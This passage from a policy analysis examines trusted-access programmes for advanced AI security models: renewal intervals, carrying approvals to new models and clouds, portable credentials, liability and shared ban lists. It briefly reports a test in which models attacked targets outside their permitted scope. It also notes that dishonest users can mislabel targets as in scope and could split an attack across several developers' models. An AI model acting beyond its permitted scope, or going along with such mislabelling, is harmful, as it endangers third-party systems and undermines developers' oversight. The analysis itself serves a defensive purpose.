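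The best date for existing members is 1 October, because it comes from OpenAI and is the most recent. Yubico's announcement may also be correct if OpenAI applied the rule to new applicants from September and gave existing members another month. The help pages don't explain the change.

Anthropic's next deadline is 15 December 2026, when the stricter sign-in rule and the ban on API keys take effect for Defense Access. Organisations can switch before then to workload identity federation, the recommended replacement for the keys. It has been generally available since June, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

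Anthropic enforces the change more gently than OpenAI does. An administrator can reactivate a Console workspace by fixing its settings, and the published rules don't include a requirement that the organisation then prove its identity again. Someone who misses the December deadline will presumably lose some working time but keep the approval.

The change may not apply to some older members for a while. In October, Anthropic said that organisations already in the programme would keep their existing access, with its security requirements, under their current terms. They would join the new tiers for newer models without reapplying. This spares them paperwork and keeps their systems working, but the older, weaker terms have no expiry date. A provider that exempts existing members should say when the exemption ends.

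Both deadlines concern the security of accounts, and neither tests whether the user still has the job or the purpose that justified the approval.

### Banks and security clearances

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, will require banks to update their information on high-risk customers at least once a year and on all other customers at least every five years. A bank must make these updates more often if the risk calls for it. It must also review the information when a customer's circumstances change or when it learns a relevant fact about the customer. Most of the regulation applies from 10 July 2027.

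US banks have more freedom over when to update customer information. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces money laundering rules, told them in 2020 that they had no general duty to do so on a fixed schedule. They must update it when their normal monitoring turns up something that changes the customer's risk. The AI programmes are closer to this approach, with event reports and monitoring but no regular date for updates.

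The US system of security clearances, which give people access to classified information, has moved from checks at fixed intervals towards continuous checks. Investigators traditionally re-examined people with Top Secret clearance every five years and people with Secret clearance every ten. Aaron Alexis, for example, received a Secret clearance in 2008 and wasn't due for reinvestigation until 2018. Police arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling, and in 2013 he killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard, where he worked as a contractor.

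Reviews after the shooting called for continuous checks. Cost and delay were also reasons to switch, since the government's backlog of background investigations reached about 725,000 cases in 2018. Continuous vetting has replaced most periodic reinvestigations. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for the names of clearance holders, and an investigator looks into any alert. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all of its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people. They still have to report events such as arrests and foreign travel, and to submit an updated questionnaire every few years.

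Continuous vetting searches databases, so it can't find a warning that nobody recorded. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and that some had deliberately not reported all they knew.

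The clearance system is a better argument for adding cheap automatic checks of outside records to model monitoring than for relying on monitoring alone, because AI developers see almost the opposite of what clearance investigators see. A developer could search company registers, directories of certificate holders and sanctions lists every night for changes affecting its approved organisations, and ask a person to look only when something has changed. Searching criminal records this way would be far more intrusive, and most companies have no legal right to do it.

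### Working out a renewal interval

A simple calculation shows how these methods affect the best renewal date. Let *c* be the cost of rechecking one holder and *T* the number of years between rechecks, so rechecking costs *c*/*T* per holder each year. Let *r* be the share of holders who become unfit each year without the provider noticing, and *L* the expected yearly loss from one unfit holder.

If holders become unfit at a steady rate, a holder who does so is on average halfway between two rechecks. She then keeps her access for *T*/2 years before the next one. The expected yearly loss per holder is therefore *r* × *L* × *T*/2, and the total yearly cost is:

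*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, equal to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

Suppose a recheck costs $50, each year 1 percent of holders become unfit, and each unfit holder causes an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Then 2*c* and *rL* are both $100, so the best interval is one year.

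| Time between rechecks | Yearly cost of rechecks | Expected yearly loss | Total per holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $200 | $12.50 | $212.50 |
| 6 months | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| 1 year | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| 2 years | $25 | $100 | $125 |
| 5 years | $10 | $250 | $260 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum. Halving or doubling the best interval raises it by only a quarter, so choosing 10 months rather than 14 makes little difference. The expected loss keeps growing with *T*, though, so this doesn't justify never rechecking.

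If event reports catch three quarters of the changes immediately, the unnoticed rate falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, the best interval becomes two years, and the total cost falls to $50, excluding the cost of handling the reports. This saving depends on the unreported changes being no more dangerous than the reported ones, which seems unlikely. A scientist who moves to another university will usually say so, while one who has started selling her access will not. If the unreported quarter are four times as harmful on average, *L* is $40,000 and the best interval returns to one year.

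The calculation also depends heavily on *L*, which nobody knows well. An *L* of $10,000 could mean that one unfit holder in 1,000 causes $10 million of damage each year. If the damage were $1 billion instead, *L* would be $1 million and the best interval about five weeks. Yearly rechecks would then have an expected cost of $5,050 per holder a year, compared with $1,000 at the best interval. For biological tools that could contribute to a pandemic, any figure for *L* would be little better than a guess, so it would be more sensible to tie each approval to a single project and end it when the project ends.

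Another assumption is that a recheck finds every unfit holder. If each recheck has only an independent 50% chance of finding an unfit holder, she keeps her access for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of half of one. The best interval in the original example then falls from a year to about seven months. But misses are often not independent. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet Union in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Someone who can deceive a check once can probably do it again, so the developer would do better to change what it checks than to pay for the same check more often.

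The formula also spreads the harm evenly over the year. That may suit a firm that gradually takes on worse clients, but not a stolen account, because the thief can do most of the damage in an afternoon. Only monitoring and secure sign-in can help with stolen accounts.

The cost of a recheck, *c*, should also include the harm to honest users. If 2 percent of them wrongly lose access at each recheck, and each loses $2,000 in work, *c* rises from $50 to $90 and the best interval rises to about 16 months.

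### Choosing dates for each tier

More dangerous access doesn't always call for more frequent rechecks. Suppose a Red Team recheck costs $500, because someone has to read test reports and call a client, and the expected loss is $100,000. Both figures are ten times those in the original example, so the best interval is still one year. The same reasoning can be applied to the EU's limits for banks. If every recheck cost the same, an interval one fifth as long would make sense for customers whose expected loss, *rL*, was 25 times as high.

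These numbers are too rough to settle a policy, but they make it hard to justify higher-tier approvals that never expire. Yearly renewal looks reasonable for Red Team Access. For a tier like Defense Access, renewal every two years may be enough if the developer also checks outside records automatically.

The renewal should focus on facts that change. The testing firm would confirm who owns it, list its testers and supply one recent report. Asking every tester for a passport again would add cost and catch very little, provided their accounts had stayed secure. Some facts are so easy to check that they shouldn't wait for the renewal. An automatic email to each user's work address every three months would show whether the address still worked, though a former employee could still answer if the firm had forgotten to close their account.

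Expiry dates need to be staggered. If a developer approves 1,200 organisations in one month and gives them all a year, it will have 1,200 renewals to review at once, on top of new applications. If it instead set each first term at random between 6 and 18 months, it would have about 100 renewals a month. Anthropic's Red Team reviews were already behind schedule in early December 2026, with no renewals to handle.

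The developer also has to decide what happens if it misses its own deadline. Under US administrative law, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides. A developer could adopt the same rule and keep its power to suspend anyone whose activity looks dangerous in the meantime.

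## Carrying an approval to a new model, account or cloud service

An approval that hasn't expired may not cover a different model, account or cloud service. OpenAI and Anthropic each released several stronger models in the second half of 2026, and many of their customers have more than one account or use the models through a cloud company. Each time a customer switches, the developer has to decide how much of the original check still counts.

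### OpenAI's approvals, model by model

The table shows how OpenAI applied its two cybersecurity tiers at the end of November 2026. "Reduced refusals" means the model refuses fewer security requests, and "standard safeguards" are the ones every user gets.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
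| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing approved users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

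Blue has become less useful as the models have improved. When OpenAI launched the tiers on 10 August, its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described Blue as access to "frontier general-purpose models", including GPT-5.6 Sol. A bug hunter who got Blue that month could use a leading model with relaxed safeguards. By the end of November she still had Blue, but on GPT-6.2 Astra she faced the same safeguards as someone who had never applied, even if OpenAI had found nothing wrong with her.

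*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that in early November OpenAI was extending early access to Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Blue. In the later list, most Blue users still have standard safeguards on Astra, so the wider access may have been by invitation.

For Red, a new model can greatly increase what the same approval allows. In OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 percent with Blue and 1.5 percent without it. A Red customer who switched from the older Cyber model to the newer one therefore got help with many more risky tasks, even if OpenAI had learned nothing new about that customer. The test measured how often the models answered, not how good the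 answers were.

OpenAI added a check for GPT-6 Cyber. It rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. It rated GPT-5.6 Cyber lower, at High. According to Riley, a select group of Red customers got the new model on 5 November, and the rest were to get it over the following weeks.

The Critical rating can't fully explain the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber, because GPT-6 Astra has the same rating and any Red customer can use it with reduced refusals. Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Perhaps OpenAI was more worried about how readily the specialised model would help with attacks than about its skill.

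### Anthropic's move from one level to three

Until 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models. All three tiers that replaced its single level also cover Mythos models and "new models moving forward", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Members of the earlier programme would keep their old access and also move, without reapplying, to what Anthropic called the "relevant" new tier for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. An organisation that Anthropic had checked in July for Opus and Sonnet could therefore get access to a Mythos model in October based on the same application.

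Anthropic didn't publish how it would choose the relevant tier. The old approval could lift the block on exploiting vulnerabilities. If Anthropic put a small testing firm with that permission in Defense Access, the firm could still do this work on Opus 4.8, but it would have to apply for Red Team Access to do it on the newer and better Opus 5.5. By early December, Anthropic had removed the passage about existing members from its rules.

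Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without needing reapproval for current models, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the original partners to find and fix flaws in important software. New applicants must show that they have the authority to test critical systems. Some original partners could probably show this, but a company that mainly scans its own code might not be able to. The words "for current models" leave Anthropic room to review members when it releases a stronger model.

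Anthropic's tiers carry over to new models more easily than OpenAI's because each tier is defined mainly by the work it permits. When Anthropic added Mythos 5.2, a user with Defense Access got a stronger model but still lacked permission to develop exploits with it. Automatic transfer is therefore safer, provided the safeguards work as well on the new model as on the old one. If someone finds a way around them, every Defense Access user could misuse the most capable model.

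### Separate accounts and cloud services

Each approval from Anthropic covers one organisation account. A water company that uses Claude Enterprise for its staff and the Claude Console for its own software has two accounts and must apply for each. If its security manager applies from the wrong account, she has to apply again or ask Anthropic's account team for help.

At OpenAI, one approval covers both the API and an organisation's ChatGPT and Codex accounts, though an administrator has to turn on access in each place. A single approval looks better for the customer, since the water company is the same company whichever product it uses. The developer does need to check that the same people control both accounts, but it can do that without asking again what the company does.

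Anthropic already lets customers carry an approval over to cloud accounts. After approval, an administrator can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google Cloud projects to the same Anthropic organisation without a new application. To prove control of a cloud account, the administrator runs a command or creates a special role in it. Mythos models take about five more business days to become available on cloud services.

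The exception is Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers can use models from several developers. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards for approved users partly because it can monitor what they do. If its software flags a suspicious request, a person may need to read the exchange to decide whether it was an authorised test or an attack. They can do this only if the exchange is stored and Anthropic can see it. Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of these flags.

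In early December 2026, the programme was therefore available on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic has already agreed to do without stored data from these customers, so they can use a service that doesn't support review. Customers without an exemption can't use the programme there, even if they are happy for Anthropic to store their requests. Anthropic plans to admit organisations without an exemption through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

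The obstacle is the particular service rather than the cloud company. Anthropic offers all three tiers through Claude Platform on AWS, which is also on Amazon's cloud. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location it uses. If a team starts using a second location and forgets this step, its setup will be incomplete even though its approval is valid.

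OpenAI's selection of models also differs on Bedrock. It lists one model there for each tier, GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red, so a Red customer who moved to Bedrock would find no listed equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI doesn't state whether an approval granted through its own API carries over to Bedrock. Until OpenAI confirms that it does, it is safer to assume that a customer needs separate approval.

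Data retention affects access even on OpenAI's own service. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include this arrangement, and customers who have it must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving customers a finished result instead of direct use of the model. In August, Anthropic let Claude Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests repairs. Customers couldn't give Mythos other instructions, and using Claude Security didn't give them access to Mythos elsewhere. Anthropic considered this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user has fewer chances to steer the model.

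### From cybersecurity to biology

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in all three tiers, so a university's virologists can't use the security team's Red Team Access to ask about influenza proteins.

This limit is the easiest to defend, because a certificate in breaking into networks is no evidence that a laboratory works safely with viruses, and the security team's manager may never have met the virologists. But the university's legal name and registration number are the same in both applications, so a developer could reuse those and ask only about the research, the people doing it and who supervises them.

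### How pilots move between aircraft

Aviation authorities solved a similar problem by separating the pilot's licence from permission to fly particular aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates without an expiry date, though pilots need regular flight reviews and usually a medical certificate to keep flying. A pilot who learned on one light single-engine aeroplane can usually fly a similar one without another test. To command a large aircraft or a jet, she needs a type rating, which the FAA adds to her existing certificate after she passes a practical test for that type.

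An AI developer could likewise keep the result of a user's identity check and reassess only whether that user should have this capability.

| What the customer changes | What the developer can keep | What it should check again |
|---|---|---|
| To a much stronger model | Identity, company registration, evidence of skill | Whether the team needs the new capability and can protect it |
| To another account of the same company | All of the above, and the purpose | Who controls the account and who will use it |
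| To another cloud service | The approval itself | Whether logging and human review work there |
| To another subject | Identity and company registration | The purpose, the people and their supervision |

Aviation also shows the risk of deciding that a new machine is close enough to the old one. The FAA let pilots of the previous Boeing 737 fly the 737 MAX on the same type rating, after a short computer course and no simulator training. The MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the nose down, and many pilots didn't know about it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA later required simulator training. Boeing had wanted to keep the training short because this made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. An AI developer has a similar commercial reason to treat its new model as an ordinary upgrade, so it should publish in advance what would trigger a fresh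 approval, such as a rise from High to Critical.

The comparison with pilots is weaker in one respect, because a second check would probably reveal less about a security tester. An examiner can see whether a pilot handles a jet badly, but a tester who deceived the developer once can probably do it again.

### Automatic transfer or a fresh approval

The main argument for automatic transfer is that repeated reviews delay defenders. Riley counts GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of 2026, and the first came out in April. If each of the three later models had required a two-week review, an approved defender would have spent a total of six weeks waiting for access to the newest model, while attackers who had found another way to get equally good tools would not have had to wait.

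The argument for requiring a fresh approval is that approving the wrong person does more harm as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An impostor whom OpenAI had approved for the older model could probably break into more systems with the newer one.

A newer model can be safer than its predecessor in some respects. In an OpenAI test that surrounded the assigned target with easily hacked services, GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked something outside its permitted scope in 5.51 percent of runs, as Riley reported. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 percent. An honest customer is therefore less likely to cause an accident with the newer model, which is a reason to move honest customers to it quickly. The result is less reassuring about dishonest customers, who can tell the model that a hospital's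 network is within scope.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when a fresh approval is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has approved 1,000 organisations and five of them mean harm. With the old model, each of the five causes an expected $200,000 of damage a year. Reviewing all 1,000 for the new model takes two weeks and costs $500 per organisation, and each honest organisation loses $1,000 for every week it waits. The reviews cost $500,000 and the delay costs about $2 million. If the review catches two of the five, it pays for itself within a year only if each would cause at least six times as much expected damage with the new model as with the old one.

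If the developer keeps the identity results and asks only about the new capability, the review costs $100 and takes two working days, so the total falls to about $500,000. Even if this shorter review catches only one of the five, it is worth its cost if the new model is at least about two and a half times as harmful as the old one. Nobody knows the multiple, and the number of challenges a model solves is a poor measure of damage. But most of the cost of the full review came from the waiting, which a developer can reduce without lowering its standards.

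Anthropic already lets an organisation use a lower tier while it reviews the application for a higher one. A developer could similarly let customers keep using the old model while it reviews their access to the new one. Since the developer knows about a new model before its customers do, it could also start the reviews early and have most decisions ready on release day.

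## Making one credential work with several developers

A testing firm that has Red Team Access from Anthropic has to start again when it applies to OpenAI. As of early December 2026, no published rule at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google lets an applicant rely on another developer's approval, and no public scheme links their programmes.

### What developers share in late 2026

Anthropic accepts outside evidence, such as a CREST accreditation, but its list of accepted evidence doesn't include another developer's approval. An applicant can download a PDF of its application and Anthropic's terms. OpenAI could read that PDF, but it would mostly learn what the applicant had said about itself, and the applicant could have edited the file.

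OpenAI also reviews each request itself. A third programme, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, gives defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to a security model called Gemini for cyber. Google does its own checks of each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams.

Anthropic and OpenAI both send organisations to Persona, so Persona may check the same business twice without either developer benefiting from the other's check.

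The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would be the obvious place for a shared scheme. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This can include potential threat actors, but the page doesn't mention shared approvals. In September 2026, the forum's *Publications* page listed nothing on joint vetting of users.

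A US government list comes closest to a common approval. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for developers and the government to choose "trusted partners" together for early access. In July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company cleared for both would have something like a shared approval, but companies would find it hard to plan for one. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described strong demand for membership and confusion about the programme.

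Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it was modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It is unclear whether it will have any role in vetting users.

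### A portable credential, step by step

The technology for a shared approval already exists. Suppose a professional body for security testers issues credentials, and a tester wants to use hers with two developers.

1. The issuer checks her passport and qualifications. It writes a digital document stating the facts it has checked, what they cover and when the credential expires, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can confirm the signature, and changing a single letter of the document would invalidate it.
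2. She keeps the document in a digital wallet, an app on her phone or computer. The wallet also holds a secret key of her own, and the credential contains the matching public key.
3. When she applies to a developer, it asks for certain facts and sends a challenge to sign, as a website does with a hardware security key. If she agrees, her wallet returns the signed challenge with those facts. A copy of the credential is useless without her key.
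4. The developer checks the issuer's signature and whether it trusts that issuer. It also checks that the credential is still valid, that the tester holds the key and that the credential covers the access she wants.
5. The developer makes its own decision. It might give her a lower access tier than she asked for, or refuse because it doesn't offer that kind of access to individuals.

She can repeat steps 3 to 5 with the second developer without sending anyone her passport again.

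"Selective disclosure" lets her prove that she is an approved security tester without revealing her passport number. The issuer turns each fact about her into a hash, a short fingerprint that can't be reversed to recover the fact. It signs the list of hashes and gives her the facts separately. She sends the developer the signed list and the single fact "approved security tester", so the developer receives her passport number only as a hash. The developer hashes the fact she sent and finds the result on the list, so it knows the issuer vouched for that fact.

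A hash alone would protect a passport number poorly. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer could hash each one until it found a match. The issuer therefore adds a long random string to each fact before hashing it, and the tester reveals the string only for the facts she discloses.

For risky access, selective disclosure would probably keep a customer's passport number and home address private, but it wouldn't make her anonymous. A developer may need her name, for instance to check it against sanctions lists. If she shows two developers the same signed list, they can also compare records and see that they have the same customer. The issuer can prevent this by giving her a batch of single-use copies.

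The issuer can revoke a credential through a status list, a long string of zeros and ones that it publishes online. Each credential contains its position in the string, and the issuer revokes it by changing the zero there to a one. Developers download the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn whose credential they are checking. One common standard requires at least 131,072 positions for this reason.

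A developer learns that a credential has been revoked only when it next checks the issuer's revocation list. If the developer checks only at sign-in and sessions last 12 hours, a thief who signs in at 9:00 can use the model until 21:00, even if the issuer revokes the credential at 9:10. Developers should therefore repeat the check during a session. They also need to decide in advance whether to lock out every holder or rely on an old copy when the list is unavailable.

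The issuer also has to learn about the misuse. If one developer catches the tester attacking a hospital and only closes her account, her credential still works with the other developer.

### Know Your Researcher Bio

Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, built a prototype of such a system for biologists at a hackathon in April 2026. It has three demonstrations:

- a portal to AI tools for biology;
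- the checkout page of a company that makes DNA to order;
- an authorisation page for a benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory.

An applicant describes her organisation and intended use, and a human reviewer decides which kinds of access to approve. In Chew's example, a small drug company approved for AI tools and low-risk DNA orders can use one credential at the first two demonstrations. The third, a synthesiser, rejects the credential until a reviewer extends the approval. None of the three receives the company's application file or the reviewer's notes.

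Each demonstration also applies its own policy once the credential has passed the common checks. The AI portal refuses a request to order DNA, even from someone approved to order it elsewhere. The checkout page sends an order to a person if there is no evidence that the DNA sequence was screened for dangerous material. Keeping the common checks separate from each policy is probably the most useful part of the design, since two AI developers are unlikely to agree on every rule.

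The prototype gave the expected answer in all 22 test cases, which included credentials that were revoked, expired, forged or presented by the wrong person. It also handled eight invented applicants correctly, including an independent researcher and a laboratory in the Global South with unusual evidence. The project supplied both the software and the tests, so these results show that the software follows its rules. They provide little evidence about whether reviewers would approve the right people, as Chew acknowledges.

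Much of the prototype is simplified. It assumes one trusted issuer and identifies the reviewer with a simple cookie, and its tests only simulate the proof that the holder has her key. The three demonstrations are pages of one application, so no independent organisation has had to decide whether to trust the issuer.

The privacy design also appears to have a gap. Chew writes that a relying party, such as a DNA company, sees little beyond a pseudonym, the approved access and the credential's status. But the credential's format also includes the holder's organisation and role, and whether she qualified through alternative evidence. The prototype checks an ordinary signed token, which normally reveals all its contents to whoever checks it. Without selective disclosure, a DNA company could distrust the independent researcher because of how she qualified.

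Chew leaves open who may issue credentials, how appeals work and what happens when countries disagree, and writes that "none of these are cryptographic problems".

### Genomic data, banks and the EU wallet

Organisations in other fields have had to answer some of these questions. In the three cases below, they share either facts about a person or a decision about one resource, and each organisation still makes some decisions itself.

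| Scheme | What organisations share | What stays local |
|---|---|---|
| GA4GH Passports | Affiliation, researcher status, accepted terms, permission for a named dataset | Each data committee's decision, and the final check by whoever hosts the data |
| Reliance between banks | Identity, beneficial owners, purpose of the account | Monitoring, the decision to accept the customer and, in most countries, liability |
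| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Legal identity, and other attributes such as professional qualifications | The decision about what those facts entitle the person to |

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genomic data, approved its first Passport specification in 2019. A Passport is a collection of signed statements called visas. A university can issue one to confirm that a scientist works there, and a data access committee can issue another to confirm that she may use a particular cancer dataset. If several platforms host that dataset, each can accept the committee's visa without asking her to apply again.

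A visa for one dataset doesn't give a scientist access to another, whose committee will want to know about her project. The equivalent for AI would be a developer's approval that works on every cloud service offering the same model, which is much less ambitious than one developer accepting another's approval. Visas can also record who made a claim, such as the scientist, a colleague, an official at her institution or a data committee. AI credentials should do the same, because her own statement that she tests a hospital's networks is much weaker evidence than the hospital's confirmation.

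Banks share the results of checks under stricter conditions. Regulation 39 of the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 lets one firm rely on another's customer checks, but the relying firm "remains liable" for any failure. It must get the customer's details immediately and arrange to receive copies of the underlying documents on request. Reliance covers the initial checks but not continuing monitoring.

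US banks get more protection when they rely on another institution's identity checks. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must be regulated and certify each year, under a contract, that it has an anti-money-laundering programme. When regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they said they wouldn't hold a bank that met these conditions responsible for the other institution's failure. This makes reliance more attractive, but it also gives the bank less reason to check the other institution's work closely.

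The EU wallet could be the technical basis for shared credentials in Europe. Regulation 2024/1183 requires each member state to offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026. People will be able to store their legal identity and other signed facts, and choose which to disclose. Organisations that want to use these facts must register, state what data they intend to request, and request nothing more. A French security tester could use the wallet to prove her name to a developer, and perhaps a professional qualification if its issuer supports the wallet. The wallet won't help a tester in Kenya, so developers would need another way to check people in most of the world.

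### Different tiers and different evidence

A tier name means little outside the programme that defined it. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue permit much the same work, but Defense Access includes Anthropic's most capable security model, while Blue provides GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards still in place. If Anthropic accepted every Blue approval for Defense Access, it would be granting access to that model based on a check OpenAI made for less risky access.

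The higher tiers are even harder to match. Anthropic's higher tier can be extended to client work, but OpenAI's Daybreak Red can't. OpenAI also doesn't publish a list of the evidence it accepts, so another developer couldn't tell what a Daybreak Red approval was based on.

Biology may get a common scale sooner. Yassif, a biosecurity expert, said NTI plans to define risk tiers for biological models and build a platform to demonstrate managed access. Two developers would still have to place their models on the scale in the same way.

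Sharing dated facts avoids much of this. A statement such as "This firm held CREST accreditation on 4 January 2027" means the same to every developer, and each developer can decide which access tier that fact supports.

### Who pays for a bad approval

Suppose an issuer charges $200 for a credential, and an impostor who gets one uses a developer's model to cause $10 million of damage. If the issuer has to pay, it would need the fees from 50,000 credentials to cover the damage, so it would probably buy expensive insurance or refuse to operate. If the developer always pays, it has a strong reason to repeat the check itself, which defeats much of the purpose of a shared credential.

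The British banking rule addresses this by making the relying firm careful about whose checks it accepts. EU law also puts pressure on issuers. National authorities supervise "qualified" providers of signed attestations. If one of these providers breaches its duties and causes damage, the law presumes that it acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. The provider can reduce its liability by telling customers in advance about limits on how they may use its service.

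A fair contract for AI credentials could divide liability according to who made the mistake. The issuer should be liable if it negligently certified an accreditation that had expired. If the accreditation was valid, but the developer gave the firm access to its riskiest tier without asking about the work or ignored warnings from its own monitoring, the developer should be liable. The issuer's liability would need a cap, and a developer would have to decide whether the cap was high enough for the access it was granting.

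### Competition law and government pressure

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers. If they agree on whom to serve, a refused customer could accuse them of a group boycott, which is suspect under US antitrust law. The risk looks lower if an independent issuer publishes its criteria and each developer decides alone what to do with the credential. If the developers set access tiers together and refused customers together, their conduct would be much harder to defend, though a good security reason would help.

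RUSI argued that governments can more easily pressure a developer that negotiates access alone, and that a shared standard would give developers more political weight to resist. This is plausible, but relying on a single shared issuer could make developers easier to pressure. The US letter of June 2026 restricted one company's models. If a government ordered a common issuer to revoke all foreign holders' credentials, those holders could lose access to every participating developer's models at once. Using several issuers under one standard would reduce this risk.

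### One false approval at three developers

The most obvious objection to a shared credential is that an impostor who gets one can use it with every developer that accepts it. Whether this makes things worse depends on what the impostor needs.

Suppose three developers each check applicants separately, and an impostor has an independent 5 percent chance of fooling each. He has about a 14 percent chance of getting into at least one and about a 0.01 percent chance of getting into all three. If all three instead require the same credential, and he has a 5 percent chance of getting it, both chances become 5 percent. The expected number of developers he gets into is 0.15 in either case. An attacker who needs only one strong model is better off with separate checks.

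That advantage disappears if developers accept the shared credential as an alternative to their own checks, because the impostor can then try the shared credential as well as the three separate checks. Separate checks are also rarely independent, since the same forged test report might fool all three reviewers.

A shared credential is more dangerous when using several models would help an attacker. The attacker could ask one model to find a flaw, another to write the exploit and a third to hide the traces, so that no developer saw the whole attack. But three developers would be watching the attacker, and if one reported the misuse, revoking the shared credential could end access to all three models.

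### Shared lists of banned users

Credentials and lists of banned users need separate rules. A credential lets developers share favorable information about someone, while a list of banned users shares unfavorable information and can affect people who never agreed to take part.

Without a shared list of exclusions, someone banned by Anthropic for preparing an attack on a water company could open an account with another developer the same afternoon. The new developer would have to discover the danger for itself, perhaps after the attack. *Know Your Scientist* proposes shared exclusions for this reason. Developers already exchange some intelligence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sharing information with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but this falls far short of an automatic ban at other companies.

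A list might miss most of the people it was meant for. The misuse cases in Anthropic's report, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Many of those users had probably never shown Anthropic a passport. A list could record their email and network addresses, but those are easy to change. A ban tied to a passport works best against people who have passed an identity check, so the list would most affect the professionals in trusted access programmes.

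If developers automatically enforce a shared ban list, a mistaken ban could end someone's career. Suppose developers ban 1,000 verified users a year and 5 percent of the bans are wrong. Without a shared list, those 50 people could turn to another developer, but with an automatic one they lose access to every participating developer. Penetration testers are at particular risk because their honest work looks much like an attack.

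British banks and other firms share records of suspected fraud through a non-profit called Cifas. A record can last for six years, and people who have one may struggle to open an account anywhere. Cifas expects its members to investigate further before refusing someone because of a record, but a busy firm can easily skip that step.

An AI ban list that gave no notice or reasons would risk an antitrust challenge in the US. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why or letting him respond. The Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law.

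FINRA has a better process. It can bar a broker from working for any member firm, but the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to a federal regulator and then to a court. If the planned AI standards body issued bans while remaining outside government oversight, it would have FINRA's power without the most important check on that power. FINRA's members also agree to its rules when they join, while an AI customer may be banned by a body she has never heard of.

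A safer system would share the evidence for a ban and let each developer decide for itself. Each entry would state the conduct, the date and how sure the reporting developer was, and it would expire unless someone renewed it. Stolen accounts would have their own category, since their owners are victims. The listed person would get notice, delayed if the police needed it, and could appeal to someone outside the reporting company. Any correction would go to everyone who had received the original entry.

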